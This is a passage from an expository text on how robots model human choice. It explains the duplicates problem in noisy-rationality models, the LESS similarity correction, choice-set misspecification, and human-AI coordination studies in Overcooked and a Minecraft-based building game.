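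## How similar routes distort the prediction

Changing the reward, as prospect theory does, doesn't fix another weakness of the choice formula. The formula's predictions depend on how many options are listed, even when several are practically the same.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, a year after Luce published his choice axiom. Economists now usually explain it with buses. Suppose a commuter has no preference between the train and a red bus, so she takes each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue, and she doesn't care about the colour. Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the train and the red bus at 1 to 1, and the blue bus is as good as the red one, so the formula predicts that she will take each of the three a third of the time. One would expect her to keep taking the train half the time and split the other half between the two colours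 of bus. Researchers who estimate choice models call this the *duplicates problem*.

### One route on the left, three on the right

For a robot, the options are more likely to be paths around a table. If there is one path on the left and one on the right, with equal rewards, the probability of the left path is

exp(βR) / (exp(βR) + exp(βR)) = 1/2

If the right side has two more paths that are almost the same as the first one there, the denominator has four equal terms, and the probability of the left path falls to 25%. The rationality coefficient β cancels out, so tuning it won't fix this.

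When the rewards differ, β matters. Having *n* copies of an option has the same effect as raising its reward by log(*n*)/β. At β = 0.5, three copies of a 12-minute walk have the same total probability as a single 9.8-minute walk. At β = 2, the equivalent time saving falls from 2.2 minutes to about half a minute.

The error arises partly because the model draws McFadden's hidden extra independently for each path, which gives the right side three chances of a large one. But the three paths differ by only a few centimetres and all pass the same bakery, so they should share one draw. Modelling the choice step by step produces the same error, because the soft Bellman equations reproduce the whole-path probabilities exactly.

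Bobu and colleagues argue that cases like this one, with three near-copies on one side, are typical of robotics. Shifting one step of a path across a room by a centimetre gives another path with nearly the same reward, so every path has many near-duplicates, though some have far more than others. A path that squeezes between two obstacles has relatively few, as does an arm movement close to the limit of a joint, while a path across open floor has a great many. If the gap on the left of the table is half a metre wide and the one on the right is a metre and a half, there will be three times as many evenly spaced paths on the right.

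Some of that imbalance may be real. Someone who wanders without much attention is more likely to end up in the wide gap than the narrow one. But someone who first decides which side to take and then walks there is choosing between two options, however many paths the software lists.

### Dividing by the crowd

Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, proposed a repair called the *attribute rule*. The person first picks an attribute, such as "bus" or "train", with a probability proportional to how much she values it, and then picks one of the options that have it. If she values buses at 3 and trains at 2, she takes the train 40% of the time, whether there is one bus or three. Under Luce's rule, with the same values, adding two more buses cuts the train's share from 40% to 18%.

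The rule also handles partial overlap. In one of their examples, an airline flies to two destinations that a traveller likes equally, and two rival airlines each fly to a different one of them. She picks the first airline 75% of the time against either rival alone, and 50% of the time against both together. If Luce's rule matches the 75% figures, it predicts 60% when all three airlines are available.

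Bobu and colleagues adapted this idea to continuous paths in a model they call LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". They describe each trajectory ξ by its features φ(ξ), such as its length and its distance from an obstacle. Trajectories with identical features should count as one option and share its probability. Since exact matches are rare in a continuous space, LESS measures *how* similar each trajectory is to all the others and divides by the total:

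p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), ξ̄) dξ̄

The numerator is ordinary noisy rationality with β set to one. The denominator is the density of similar trajectories, which is large in a crowded region and small in a sparse one. For the similarity s, they use a bell-shaped function, or *kernel*, of the distance between features:

s(x, ξ̄) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) exp(−‖x − φ(ξ̄)‖² / (2σ²))

The bandwidth σ sets how close two trajectories have to be to count as similar. Suppose all four paths around the table are equally good, the left one is far from the rest, and the three on the right are all the same distance from each other. If we scale the kernel so that a path's similarity to itself is 1, LESS gives these results:

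| Distance between the right-hand paths | Similarity of each pair | Density at each right-hand path | Probability of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 50% |
| 1σ | 0.61 | 2.21 | 42% |
| 2σ | 0.14 | 1.27 | 30% |
| 3σ | 0.01 | 1.02 | 25% |

LESS's prediction therefore depends heavily on σ, which determines whether the right-hand paths count as one option, three, or something in between. Bobu and colleagues automatically choose the σ that makes a sample of trajectories most probable under the resulting density. As printed, this rule would push σ to zero, because each trajectory is included in its own density and a narrower kernel has a taller peak. Statisticians normally prevent this by leaving each point out of its own sum, and Bobu and colleagues' program presumably did something similar.

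A more basic worry is that this σ comes from the spread of the sampled trajectories, not from people. Gul and colleagues insist that whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser. A commuter who likes blue doesn't see the two buses as the same, and only her choices can reveal this. LESS instead assumes that people group paths by the robot's features, on a scale set by the robot's sample.

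### Asking people to choose a path

Bobu and colleagues first tested the model online. Some people told to take a short path that avoids an obstacle may also prefer going left, so the researchers measured that preference in a control group before making any predictions.

Eighty people were recruited through Mechanical Turk, and 3 were excluded for failing an attention check. Everyone saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle. The control group could choose a left path, a right path that was its mirror image and equal in length, or a bad path through the obstacle. The bad path served as the attention check. The test group had the same options plus two more paths on the right, with the same colour, length and number of turns as the original right path.

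In the control group, 47.5% went left, so the odds of the left path against one right path were about 0.9 to 1. With three right paths, noisy rationality predicts that 0.9/(0.9 + 3), or 23%, will go left. If the three right paths are treated as exact duplicates, LESS still predicts 47.5%. In the test group, 41% went left.

The result differed significantly from the noisily rational prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). However, the test group had only 37 people, so 41% is 15 people. The test also treats both predictions as exact, although they are based on a figure of 47.5% from just 40 people. If we allow for sampling error in both groups, the p-value against noisy rationality rises from about 0.01 to about 0.08. The evidence still leans towards LESS, but it would not if a few more people had chosen differently.

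Finding no difference between the data and the LESS forecast also does not confirm the forecast. Bobu and colleagues separately tested how closely the data matched each prediction. The result implies that the true share of people going left was within about 16 percentage points of the LESS forecast and within 28 points of the noisy rationality forecast.

The assumption that the right-hand paths are exact duplicates may have been too strong. If they were one bandwidth apart, as in the second row of the table, LESS would predict 40%, very close to what people did. This calculation was made after the fact, so it shouldn't count as a success for the model. People also preferred one of the three right-hand paths, the one that ran furthest along the edge of the grid, which neither model predicted. So they were paying attention to something the features left out.

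### Learning too much or too little from one demonstration

The same crowding affects a robot that uses the model backward, to infer preferences from behaviour. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that a woman prefers the left side of the table and 50% that she prefers the right. Her preferred side is worth two points more to her, and β is 0.5. If each side has one path, seeing her take either path raises the robot's probability that she prefers that side to 73%.

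Suppose a person can take one path on the left or three on the right. If she goes left, the robot becomes 81% sure that she prefers the left, but if she takes one of the right-hand paths, it becomes only 63% sure that she prefers the right, even though her behaviour is equally informative in both cases. The robot learns too much from a path with few similar alternatives and too little from a path with many, because each equally good alternative adds to the denominator and lowers the chosen path's predicted probability. If the three right-hand paths are exact duplicates, LESS restores the 73% that the robot would reach for either side with one path on each.

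Bobu and colleagues checked the effect in a simulated grid with two objects, where the robot had to learn whether to stay near each object or keep away. For each of eight true reward functions, they generated 150 sets of demonstrations, once with simulated people who followed LESS and once with simulated people who followed noisy rationality. The robot tried to recover the reward function with each model, and did better with the one that had generated the demonstrations. The choice of model therefore matters, but a simulation can't show which model better describes real people, so the practical case for LESS still depends on the 37 people in the online test.

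In one simulated case, noisy rationality led the robot to the right conclusion by luck. Most of the demonstrations kept away from both objects and lay in a sparse region, while two passed closer to the lower object and lay in a somewhat denser region. The noisily rational robot gave those two almost no weight and became confident that the person wanted to avoid both objects, which was true. The LESS robot gave them more weight and remained unsure whether the person wanted to avoid both objects or didn't mind the lower one. If the two misleading demonstrations had been in the sparse region, the noisily rational robot would have become confident in the wrong explanation.

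The researchers also simulated people who judged similarity by two features the robot didn't know about, the path's average horizontal and vertical position. LESS still did better than noisy rationality. But the researchers treat this result with caution, because if a hidden feature made every path look distinct to the person, her choices would approach ordinary noisy rationality and correcting for similarity would do harm.

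### Twelve people and a coffee mug

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible movements of a real robot arm, so the software sums over a sample instead. The density of the sample depends partly on chance. Bobu and colleagues wanted to know how much the robot's conclusions changed between samples.

Twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. They had to keep the mug close to the table in one task, away from a laptop in another, and away from their own body in the last. For each demonstration, the program inferred the person's preferences ten times, each time from a different sample of alternative trajectories. The researchers measured how much the ten results differed for samples of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 trajectories.

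In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers with samples of up to 100 trajectories, but the difference was not significant with 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend. In the task about the person's own body, the two models differed significantly only at 1,000, and the researchers suspect that this task's demonstrations were more ambiguous.

Bobu and colleagues then pooled all 12 demonstrations of each task, as a designer might do to teach the robot what people want on average, and the result reversed. Noisy rationality now gave the more consistent answers, most clearly with the smallest samples. They suggest this is because noisy rationality learns too much from demonstrations in sparse regions. Among 12 demonstrations, at least one is likely to lie in a sparse region, and it dominates the conclusion whichever sample the program draws.

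If so, the noisily rational robot was consistent because it learned mostly from one or two of the twelve people. Consistency is a weak measure here, because a robot that learned nothing from any demonstration would be perfectly consistent. The same weakness applies to the earlier result in favour of LESS. The study could not measure accuracy, because nobody knew the participants' true reward functions. Bobu and colleagues leave open whether noisy rationality is preferable when there are many varied demonstrations.

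### Other corrections for overlap

Transport researchers have worked on this problem for longer, because routes through a city share streets. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews their methods. *Path-size* corrections give a route less weight the more of it other routes share. *Nested* models change how strongly related options compete. *Perturbed utility* models spread the traveller's probability over individual stretches of road instead of a list of routes, which automatically links routes that share a stretch. The whole-path taxi model described earlier has none of these corrections, so two routes that differ by one block count as two full options.

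Tran and colleagues also warn that a model may need to account for several kinds of correlation, and that correcting for one does not correct for the others. For example, correcting for shared streets does not capture the habit of a traveller who takes the same route every day.

Similarity corrections have recently appeared in work on language models too. In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) studied small models that pick one option from a list, for example to decide what a bank's customer is asking for. These models turn their scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula. Adding five paraphrases of a wrong option cut one model's accuracy from 96% to 57%. Dividing each option's weight by its number of near-copies, much as LESS does, raised accuracy to 74% without retraining.

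The correction failed on another program, which reads all the options together, because the copies had already changed the scores before the formula was applied. In 32 of 100 cases, a copy of the wrong option overtook the correct answer, and dividing by the number of copies corrected none of these errors. LESS similarly assumes that adding paths leaves the reward of each existing path unchanged. That assumption seems safe for a walk around a table, but less so in a shop, where a row of similar products can change how a customer judges all of them.

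Near-copies can distort a learned reward even when people only ever compare two things at a time. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) examined the standard way of learning a reward function from pairwise comparisons of a language model's answers, which ranks the answers by their average win rate. Suppose people disagree, and answer A beats B 70% of the time but beats C only 40% of the time, while C beats B 55% of the time. C has the higher average. If someone adds a near-copy of B, A beats that about 70% of the time too, and its average rises above C's, although nobody's preferences have changed. Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to answers that resemble others, and prove that near-copies then have little effect on the learned reward.

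Robotics researchers have been slower to adopt such corrections. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the plain formula over an assumed choice set, both for demonstrations and for other kinds of feedback.

### How many options a robot should offer

Under noisy rationality, every extra option takes probability away from the one the person wants. This affects robots that decide what to offer people. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a robot that tries to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have, without guessing which goal they have now. They then work out how many options this robot would offer.

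Suppose the menu has *k* options, each of which achieves a different goal. The option the person wants has a value of 1 to her and the others have a value of 0. She picks the right one with probability

P = exp(β) / (exp(β) + k − 1)

Heitzig and Potham measure her power as the logarithm of k × P^ζ. The factor k rewards the robot for offering more goals. The exponent ζ is above 1 and penalises it for making each goal less certain. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best length:

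k ≈ (exp(β) − 1) / (ζ − 1)

The robot offers six options when β = 2 and ζ = 2, and 19 when the person's β is 3. If it assumed that people choose perfectly, it would have no reason to limit the number of options.

The person often fails to get what she wants, even though giving a less reliable chooser a shorter menu seems sensible. She succeeds only 60% of the time with six options and β = 2, and 53% of the time with 19 options and β = 3. A designer who wants a higher success rate can raise ζ. At ζ = 5 and β = 2, the robot offers two options and she picks correctly 88% of the time. The length of the menu therefore depends as much on the designer's value judgement about reliability as on the human model. Heitzig and Potham derived the menu lengths mathematically and did not test them on people.

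The duplicates problem also carries over. Suppose the person wants coffee and the menu lists coffee and five kinds of tea. The formula counts each tea as a separate alternative and gives her a 60% chance of choosing coffee. If she sees the teas as one alternative, her chance is 88%, and a robot that shortened the menu to prevent mistakes would remove teas that never confused her. Someone who wanted one particular tea might have more trouble, since similar options are easy to mix up. A single β for the whole menu can't represent both customers.

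### Options the person never considered

LESS corrects for counting one option several times, but a robot can also count options that the person was never choosing among. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive, flashy packet and a cheaper, dull one with more peanuts. She notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

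If her preference is again worth two points and β is 0.5, the purchase raises the robot's confidence that she prefers flashy packets from 50% to 73%. But she actually had only one option, which she would have bought whatever her tastes, so the robot's confidence should stay at 50%.

A similarity correction wouldn't help, because the two packets are quite different. Lowering β would make the robot update less on each purchase, but still in the wrong direction.

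Freedman and colleagues then simulated people who showed a robot how to cross a grid containing patches of lava. Each simulated person chose the best path available to her, and the robot inferred her reward function from an incorrect list of the paths she could have shown. The researchers measured *regret*, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the correct list. There were 24 runs of each kind:

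| Is the best path available to the person? | The robot's list compared with hers | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her paths | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds paths she doesn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds paths she doesn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

When the person can show the best path, errors in the list roughly cancel out on average, and some help. The first two rows are exact opposites because swapping the two lists turns one kind of error into the other. The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did.

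The last row is much worse, although half of its average comes from a single run with a regret of 24.7. In an example of this kind, the person has only two paths, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list leaves out her other path and includes shorter paths with less lava that she could not have shown. Although she made no mistake, her choice is the longest path on the list and has the most lava, so the robot infers that she likes long paths and lava, the opposite of what she wants.

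The researchers drew these lists at random, which they acknowledge isn't realistic. They also tried a more natural error, in which the simulated person assumes that a demonstration has to finish at the square marked "goal", because that is what the word usually means. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, and its list includes a path that avoids the lava and ends somewhere else. The person never considers that path and shows a long one through lava. The robot infers that the person rejected the safe path, and its regret is 0.67.

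If the person does something that isn't on the list, the robot can detect that its list is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. For the undetectable cases, Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a long list, which makes the disastrous combination in the last row less likely. But under plain noisy rationality, a longer list also brings in more near-duplicates, which will cluster wherever there is most room, so a designer who follows this advice will probably need a similarity correction as well. Neither the longer list nor the correction reveals what the shopper noticed, so the robot may have to ask her.

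## People who repeat the same mistakes in a shared kitchen game

Prospect theory changes how the model values each option, and LESS changes how it counts them. Both still treat each choice as an independent random draw, so neither can represent a person who makes the same mistake every time. Much of the research on this problem uses Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Players repeat the same few chores, so their habits show within minutes.

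### Two cooks and a pot of onions

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the game to test how well software cooperates with people. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. A game of 400 steps lasts about a minute.

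The researchers designed five kitchens, each posing a different challenge. In Cramped Room, the cooks get in each other's way. In Coordination Ring, they have to agree whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup without the other. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter route to different things. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them round it.

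Developers often train game-playing agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This works in games like Go because an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a competitive agent picks a branch worth 3 points, the most it could get against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 that depends on its partner, but the partner goes the wrong way and the agent gets 1, the worst result available.

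The researchers recorded pairs of people playing and kept between 12 and 17 games of about three minutes for each kitchen. They applied behaviour cloning to half of these games to build a human model, and to the other half to build a *proxy*, a second model that stood in for a person in simulated tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with the human model as its partner, and compared it with agents that had trained only with copies of themselves or with a small population of other agents.

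The self-play agents did extremely well with their own copies but far worse with the proxy. The agent that had practised with the human model did much better with the proxy. Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best rival in the other two. Across all five kitchens, it scored significantly higher than self-play (p = 0.01) and the population (p < 0.01).

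The researchers calculated these p-values without 41 games. Some were incomplete, and in others the participant seemed to be testing the agent, for instance by standing in its way. When the uncooperative games are included, the lead over self-play is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The self-play agents often failed because they had learned only one way to play. In Asymmetric Advantages they used only the top pot, and waited for the person to deliver soup from it while that person was busy filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring they usually moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent with the human model could lead or follow, depending on what it was carrying.

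People also learned to work around the agents, which the proxy cannot do. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the gap between agents was smaller with real partners than in simulation.

The human model was useful without being very accurate, but its randomness seems to have mattered. The researchers also tried a planner that searched for the best sequence of moves given the cloned model. To keep the search manageable, they removed the randomness from the cloned models, so each always took its most likely action. The planner and the proxy then often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

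### Why the past drops out of the forecast

Carroll and colleagues compared a model cloned from human play with the assumption that people play like the agent. They did not test noisy rationality, which lies somewhere between the two. Laidlaw and Dragan tested it in the paper that showed why it cannot learn a person's habits.

Under noisy rationality, the probability of a whole trajectory is a product of separate factors for each step:

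P(s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T) = P(s₁) × Π π(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Here π is the policy that the soft Bellman equations give. To forecast the action at step t, we divide the probability of the history including that action by the probability of the history without it. Every earlier factor appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves

P(a_t | s₁, a₁, …, s_t) = π(a_t | s_t)

This is why the model still gives the commuter a 27% chance of taking her 12-minute route on the fifth day, after four days of taking it instead of the 10-minute one. Adding yesterday's route to the state doesn't change this probability, because the reward doesn't depend on which route she took yesterday.

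The proof assumes that the robot knows both the reward and β. If the robot re-estimates β every day, four trips on the longer route push β to zero and its forecast to 50%, and the forecast stays there however many more times she takes that route. If it re-estimates the reward instead, it mistakes her habit for a preference, as in the park example.

### Choosing a whole policy

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative is the *Boltzmann policy distribution*. They assume that a person chooses a whole policy and then sticks to it. The exponential rule now applies to policies:

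P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, with later rewards discounted. This distribution is the robot's belief before it has seen the person do anything. After each action, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the policies that made the action likely:

P(π | history) ∝ P(π) × Π π(a_t | s_t)

The forecast for the next action is the average of all the policies' forecasts, weighted by these probabilities.

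Suppose the commuter has one of two habits. She takes either the shorter route on 90% of days or the longer route on 90% of days. Her average reward per day is −10.2 with the first habit and −11.8 with the second, so at β = 0.5 the robot starts with 69% on the first and 31% on the second. Its forecasts then change as follows:

| Days on the longer route so far | Probability that it is her habit | Forecast of the longer route tomorrow | Forecast under noisy rationality |
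|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 35% | 27% |
| 1 | 80% | 74% | 27% |
| 2 | 97% | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 90% | 27% |

The robot still knows that the longer route is worse for her. It has learned only that she takes it.

This example uses the reward for a single day, whereas J adds up future rewards, so a lasting habit lowers J far more than one lapse does. Over 20 days, without discounting, the gap between the two habits grows from 1.6 minutes to 32. With the same β, the robot would start at odds of about 9 million to 1 in favour of the shorter route, and after it saw the person take the longer one for four days, the odds would still be more than 1,000 to 1. A β that suits single choices can therefore leave the robot almost unable to recognise habits when the same value is used for policies.

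The model also needs a starting distribution over policies before it accounts for reward. A setting called α controls how consistent the model assumes people are. With six possible actions, and ignoring reward, seeing someone take an action once raises the predicted chance that she repeats it in the same state from 17% to 55% if α = 0.2, but only to 29% if α = 1. Laidlaw and Dragan used α = 0.2, which also predicted real players better than α = 1 in every kitchen they tried.

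### Approximating it with neural networks

A policy for Overcooked gives the probability of each of the six actions in every state of the kitchen, so a program cannot list the policies or add them up. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the state and a string of 1,000 random numbers and returns action probabilities, with each string producing a different policy. The training maximises the average of βJ(π) plus the entropy of the distribution of policies, so it favours high-reward policies that differ from one another.

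The reward part is ordinary reinforcement learning. The entropy is too hard to compute directly, so a second network is trained to tell the generated policies from random ones. The better it does this, the further the policies have moved from the variety of the starting distribution, and the larger the penalty they receive in training.

The researchers also avoid calculating the Bayesian update. They draw 50,000 policies, play out a game with each, and train another network to predict the next action from the game so far. To predict well, the network has to infer what kind of player is acting. These steps use no human data, but they do require the reward function and a simulator of the kitchen.

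### Predicting real players

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings from Carroll's study of people playing together in Cramped Room, Forced Coordination and Coordination Ring. They scored each model by its *cross-entropy*, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and assigning equal probability to six actions scores log 6, about 1.79.

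In all three kitchens, neither noisy rationality nor a self-play policy predicted better than guessing. The new model predicted almost as well as behaviour cloning, although the cloned model had learned from other people's games in the same kitchen and the new one had only the three minutes or so of the game in progress. Laidlaw and Dragan give these scores only as bar charts. In their examples, a player returns to the same spot several times and makes the same poor move. The new model soon predicts that move, while noisy rationality keeps predicting the better one.

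Part of the gap comes from pauses and has little to do with habits. The game runs at nearly seven steps per second, and at most steps people do nothing. Noisy rationality treats each pause as a small mistake and keeps predicting a move. In an appendix, Laidlaw and Dragan tested a version of their model that had no reward information and learned about each player from scratch. It rivalled behaviour cloning, largely because it consistently predicted that people would stay put. When the researchers removed the pauses from the data, this version did badly and noisy rationality did better than before, but behaviour cloning and the full model still beat noisy rationality. The full model's lead without the pauses is stronger evidence for the policy distribution than the headline result, which includes them.

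The researchers set β to 10 for both models instead of fitting it to the players, because with any more noise the simulated cooks earned almost nothing. At β = 0, noisy rationality is the same as guessing evenly, so a fitted β would have done at least as well as guessing on the games used to fit it. It would still have missed the repeated mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that noisy rationality fails at the noise level a simulated cook needs to play competently, which is probably the level a designer without human data would choose.

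In a separate simulation, people walked back and forth around an obstacle to pick apples. The new model predicted their paths better than noisy rationality did, even when they tossed a coin to decide which way to go around. Noisy rationality always allowed some chance that they would turn back halfway, which they never did.

### Cooperating without using the past

An agent trained with a more accurate model of people should be a better partner for them. Laidlaw and Dragan trained cooperative agents with each human model, then paired them with a cloned proxy for a human player. Agents trained with noisily rational partners tended to do poorly. Those trained with the policy distribution did better in all three kitchens, though not always better than agents trained with a cloned model.

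Laidlaw and Dragan trained one version of the agent that saw only the current state and another that also remembered the person's earlier actions. Only the second could recognise a habit, but it scored about the same as the first. They think this may be because agents with memory are hard to train. Adapting to individuals therefore can't explain most of the better results, which probably came from practice with many different but self-consistent partners.

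The proxy may also have hidden the benefit of memory. A cloned model blends the habits of the several people it copies, and it doesn't adapt to its partner. Real people would be a better test, but the study did not pair any of these agents with a person.

Relying on a known reward is a more basic limit. In Overcooked everyone knows that soup earns points, so a roundabout route must be a mistake. At home, somebody who always takes the long way round the table might like the view. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) instead treats consistent deviations as hidden preferences. In its example, a player dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. An agent that has practised only with reward-seeking partners adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. An agent that had learned to expect such tastes could have fetched tomatoes. It could do this without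 knowing whether the player likes tomatoes or picks them up out of habit, but a robot writing a shopping list would need to know which.

### Copying people in a larger game

Behaviour cloning needs recordings from the setting being modelled, and its errors build up as it reaches situations the recordings don't cover. Reward-based models need no recordings, but they may not match how any real person behaves. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in a much bigger game, based on Minecraft, in which an assistant helps a person build a house without knowing the plan. The game has more than 20,000 possible actions at each step and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

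They recorded five people over 18 building sessions and tested several human models on the data. One was a reinforcement-learning policy with added randomness, which approximates noisy rationality. Another used AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through future moves. They also tested behaviour cloning and piKL, which searches for rewarding actions but starts from the cloned model's prediction of what a person would do.

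| Human model | Cross-entropy with people building alone | House finished after 5 minutes | House finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate noisy rationality | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Cloning with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 12.23 means that the model typically gave the person's actual move a probability of about 1 in 200,000. Giving all 20,000 actions equal probability would score about 10. The noisily rational builder did worse than that because it put too much probability on moves the person didn't make. It also worked far faster than any person.

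A few confident errors can dominate this kind of average. In the kitchen study, Carroll and colleagues raised any probability below 0.001 to that value before scoring, so no model could score worse than 6.9. The figure of 12.23 from the house-building study also doesn't reflect the best possible β, because the researchers trained the policy without fitting its noise to their participants. A noisier policy would have scored better and built more slowly. It probably wouldn't have come near 1.89, because people also decide in what order to build a house, and evenly scattered errors don't reproduce that order.

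The cloned model predicts single moves best but is too slow over a whole session, while the mixture is slightly less accurate but has a realistic pace. The mixture resembles Ortega and Braun's version of the choice formula, which multiplies the exponential of the reward by default probabilities, with recorded human play supplying the defaults. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a cloned model with a memory of earlier moves predicted people better than one that saw only the current state. Some of this advantage may come from recognising a player's skill rather than any particular habit.

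The researchers trained their final assistant with the mixture as its partner. In simulation, it built about a quarter of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating the expert. Participants particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. But the researchers did not try assistants trained with the other human models, so the study doesn't show how much the mixture contributed to these results.

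### Adding habits to noisy rationality

Habit can also be modelled separately, as Heitzig and Potham do by mixing a habitual default policy with noisy rationality. If the commuter acts on habit half the time, and her habit is to take the longer route on 90% of days, the forecast for the longer route is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 27%, or about 58%. Noisy rationality alone gives 27%, and could never give more than 50%.

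This mixture adds the two components, while Ortega and Braun multiply them, so the two versions predict different behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose roadworks turn the 12-minute route into a 60-minute one. In the added version, she still takes it at least 45% of the time, because on habitual days she ignores the reward. In the multiplied version at β = 0.5, she almost never takes it, because of the extra 50 minutes. People probably fall between the two. Somebody might absent-mindedly drive into the roadworks on Monday but would be unlikely to do it again on Thursday.

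Neither version learns a habit by itself. If the designer fixes the default policy in advance, the forecast still depends only on the current state, so four days of watching the person do not change it. The robot would also need a belief about this person's defaults, which again requires the Bayesian update over policies. Heitzig and Potham proposed the mixture as part of a theory and did not test it on people.

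The defaults are hard to infer from observation because people explain their own habits as intentions. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) gives this as its reason for collecting habits from psychological studies and questionnaires instead of inferring them from daily behaviour. The resulting dataset pairs 571 examples of habits, such as wiping one's mouth after drinking or scratching one's head when thinking hard, with the cues that trigger them. A robot that knew the cue could predict the movement without assigning it any reward. However, the dataset is meant to make simulated characters look more human, and it doesn't identify which of these habits a given person has.

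A robot can also keep a ready-made list of policies. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot has a "policy bank" for each goal, containing realistic ways a person might pursue it. This is much simpler than generating policies from random numbers, but the robot can recognise only behaviour that is in the bank.

The policy bank and the policy distribution both assume that the person's policy stays the same throughout the interaction. In new Overcooked experiments, *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) found that pairs of people improved from one game to the next as they worked out a shared strategy. A robot that had identified a player's mistakes in the first game would then expect some mistakes that the player no longer made. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* allows for improvement by limiting the total error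 in a person's estimates of reward. For example, if the total grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, the upper limit on the average error per round after 10,000 rounds is a tenth of the limit after 100. This fits people whose mistakes diminish over time, but not people who keep taking the same wrong route for years.

### Good partners without a model of people

In 2019 Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that training with a human model might have helped their agent only by exposing it to more varied situations, and not because the model copied people. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training a single agent on many different kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating.

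Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that self-play across many kitchens produces agents that cooperate well with people, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues also varied the partners. They trained a set of agents by self-play on computer-generated kitchens, kept copies from early, middle and late in training to represent different skill levels, and then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them.

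Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two of the original kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than the rest in both, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. Four of the other five agents had trained on those kitchens, which the new agent had never seen. The study did not include an agent trained with a cloned human model, so it can't show that variety in training works better than modelling people.

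The agent learned to predict its partners because its training rewarded it for guessing the next state of the kitchen. It predicted people's movements better than chance, especially those of people who scored well. It also adapted to simulated partners. With a skilled one, it put its onion in the nearest pot and left the rest to them, while with a beginner it finished filling a different pot so that at least one soup got started. Zhang and colleagues found that it had picked up a partner's general level of skill but not their particular intentions.

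Explicitly predicting a partner's behaviour still seems to help. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) used a language model's reasoning to build a readable set of decision rules for Overcooked. In games with real people, the version that predicted its partner's behaviour and acted on the prediction had the highest average score in all five kitchens. For example, if it predicted that the person would deliver a finished soup, it started on the onions for the next one.

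An agent that only cooperates well is less useful when a robot has to infer what people want. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that agents from varied populations contain no explicit human model, so a designer can't use them to infer a reward function from people's behaviour.

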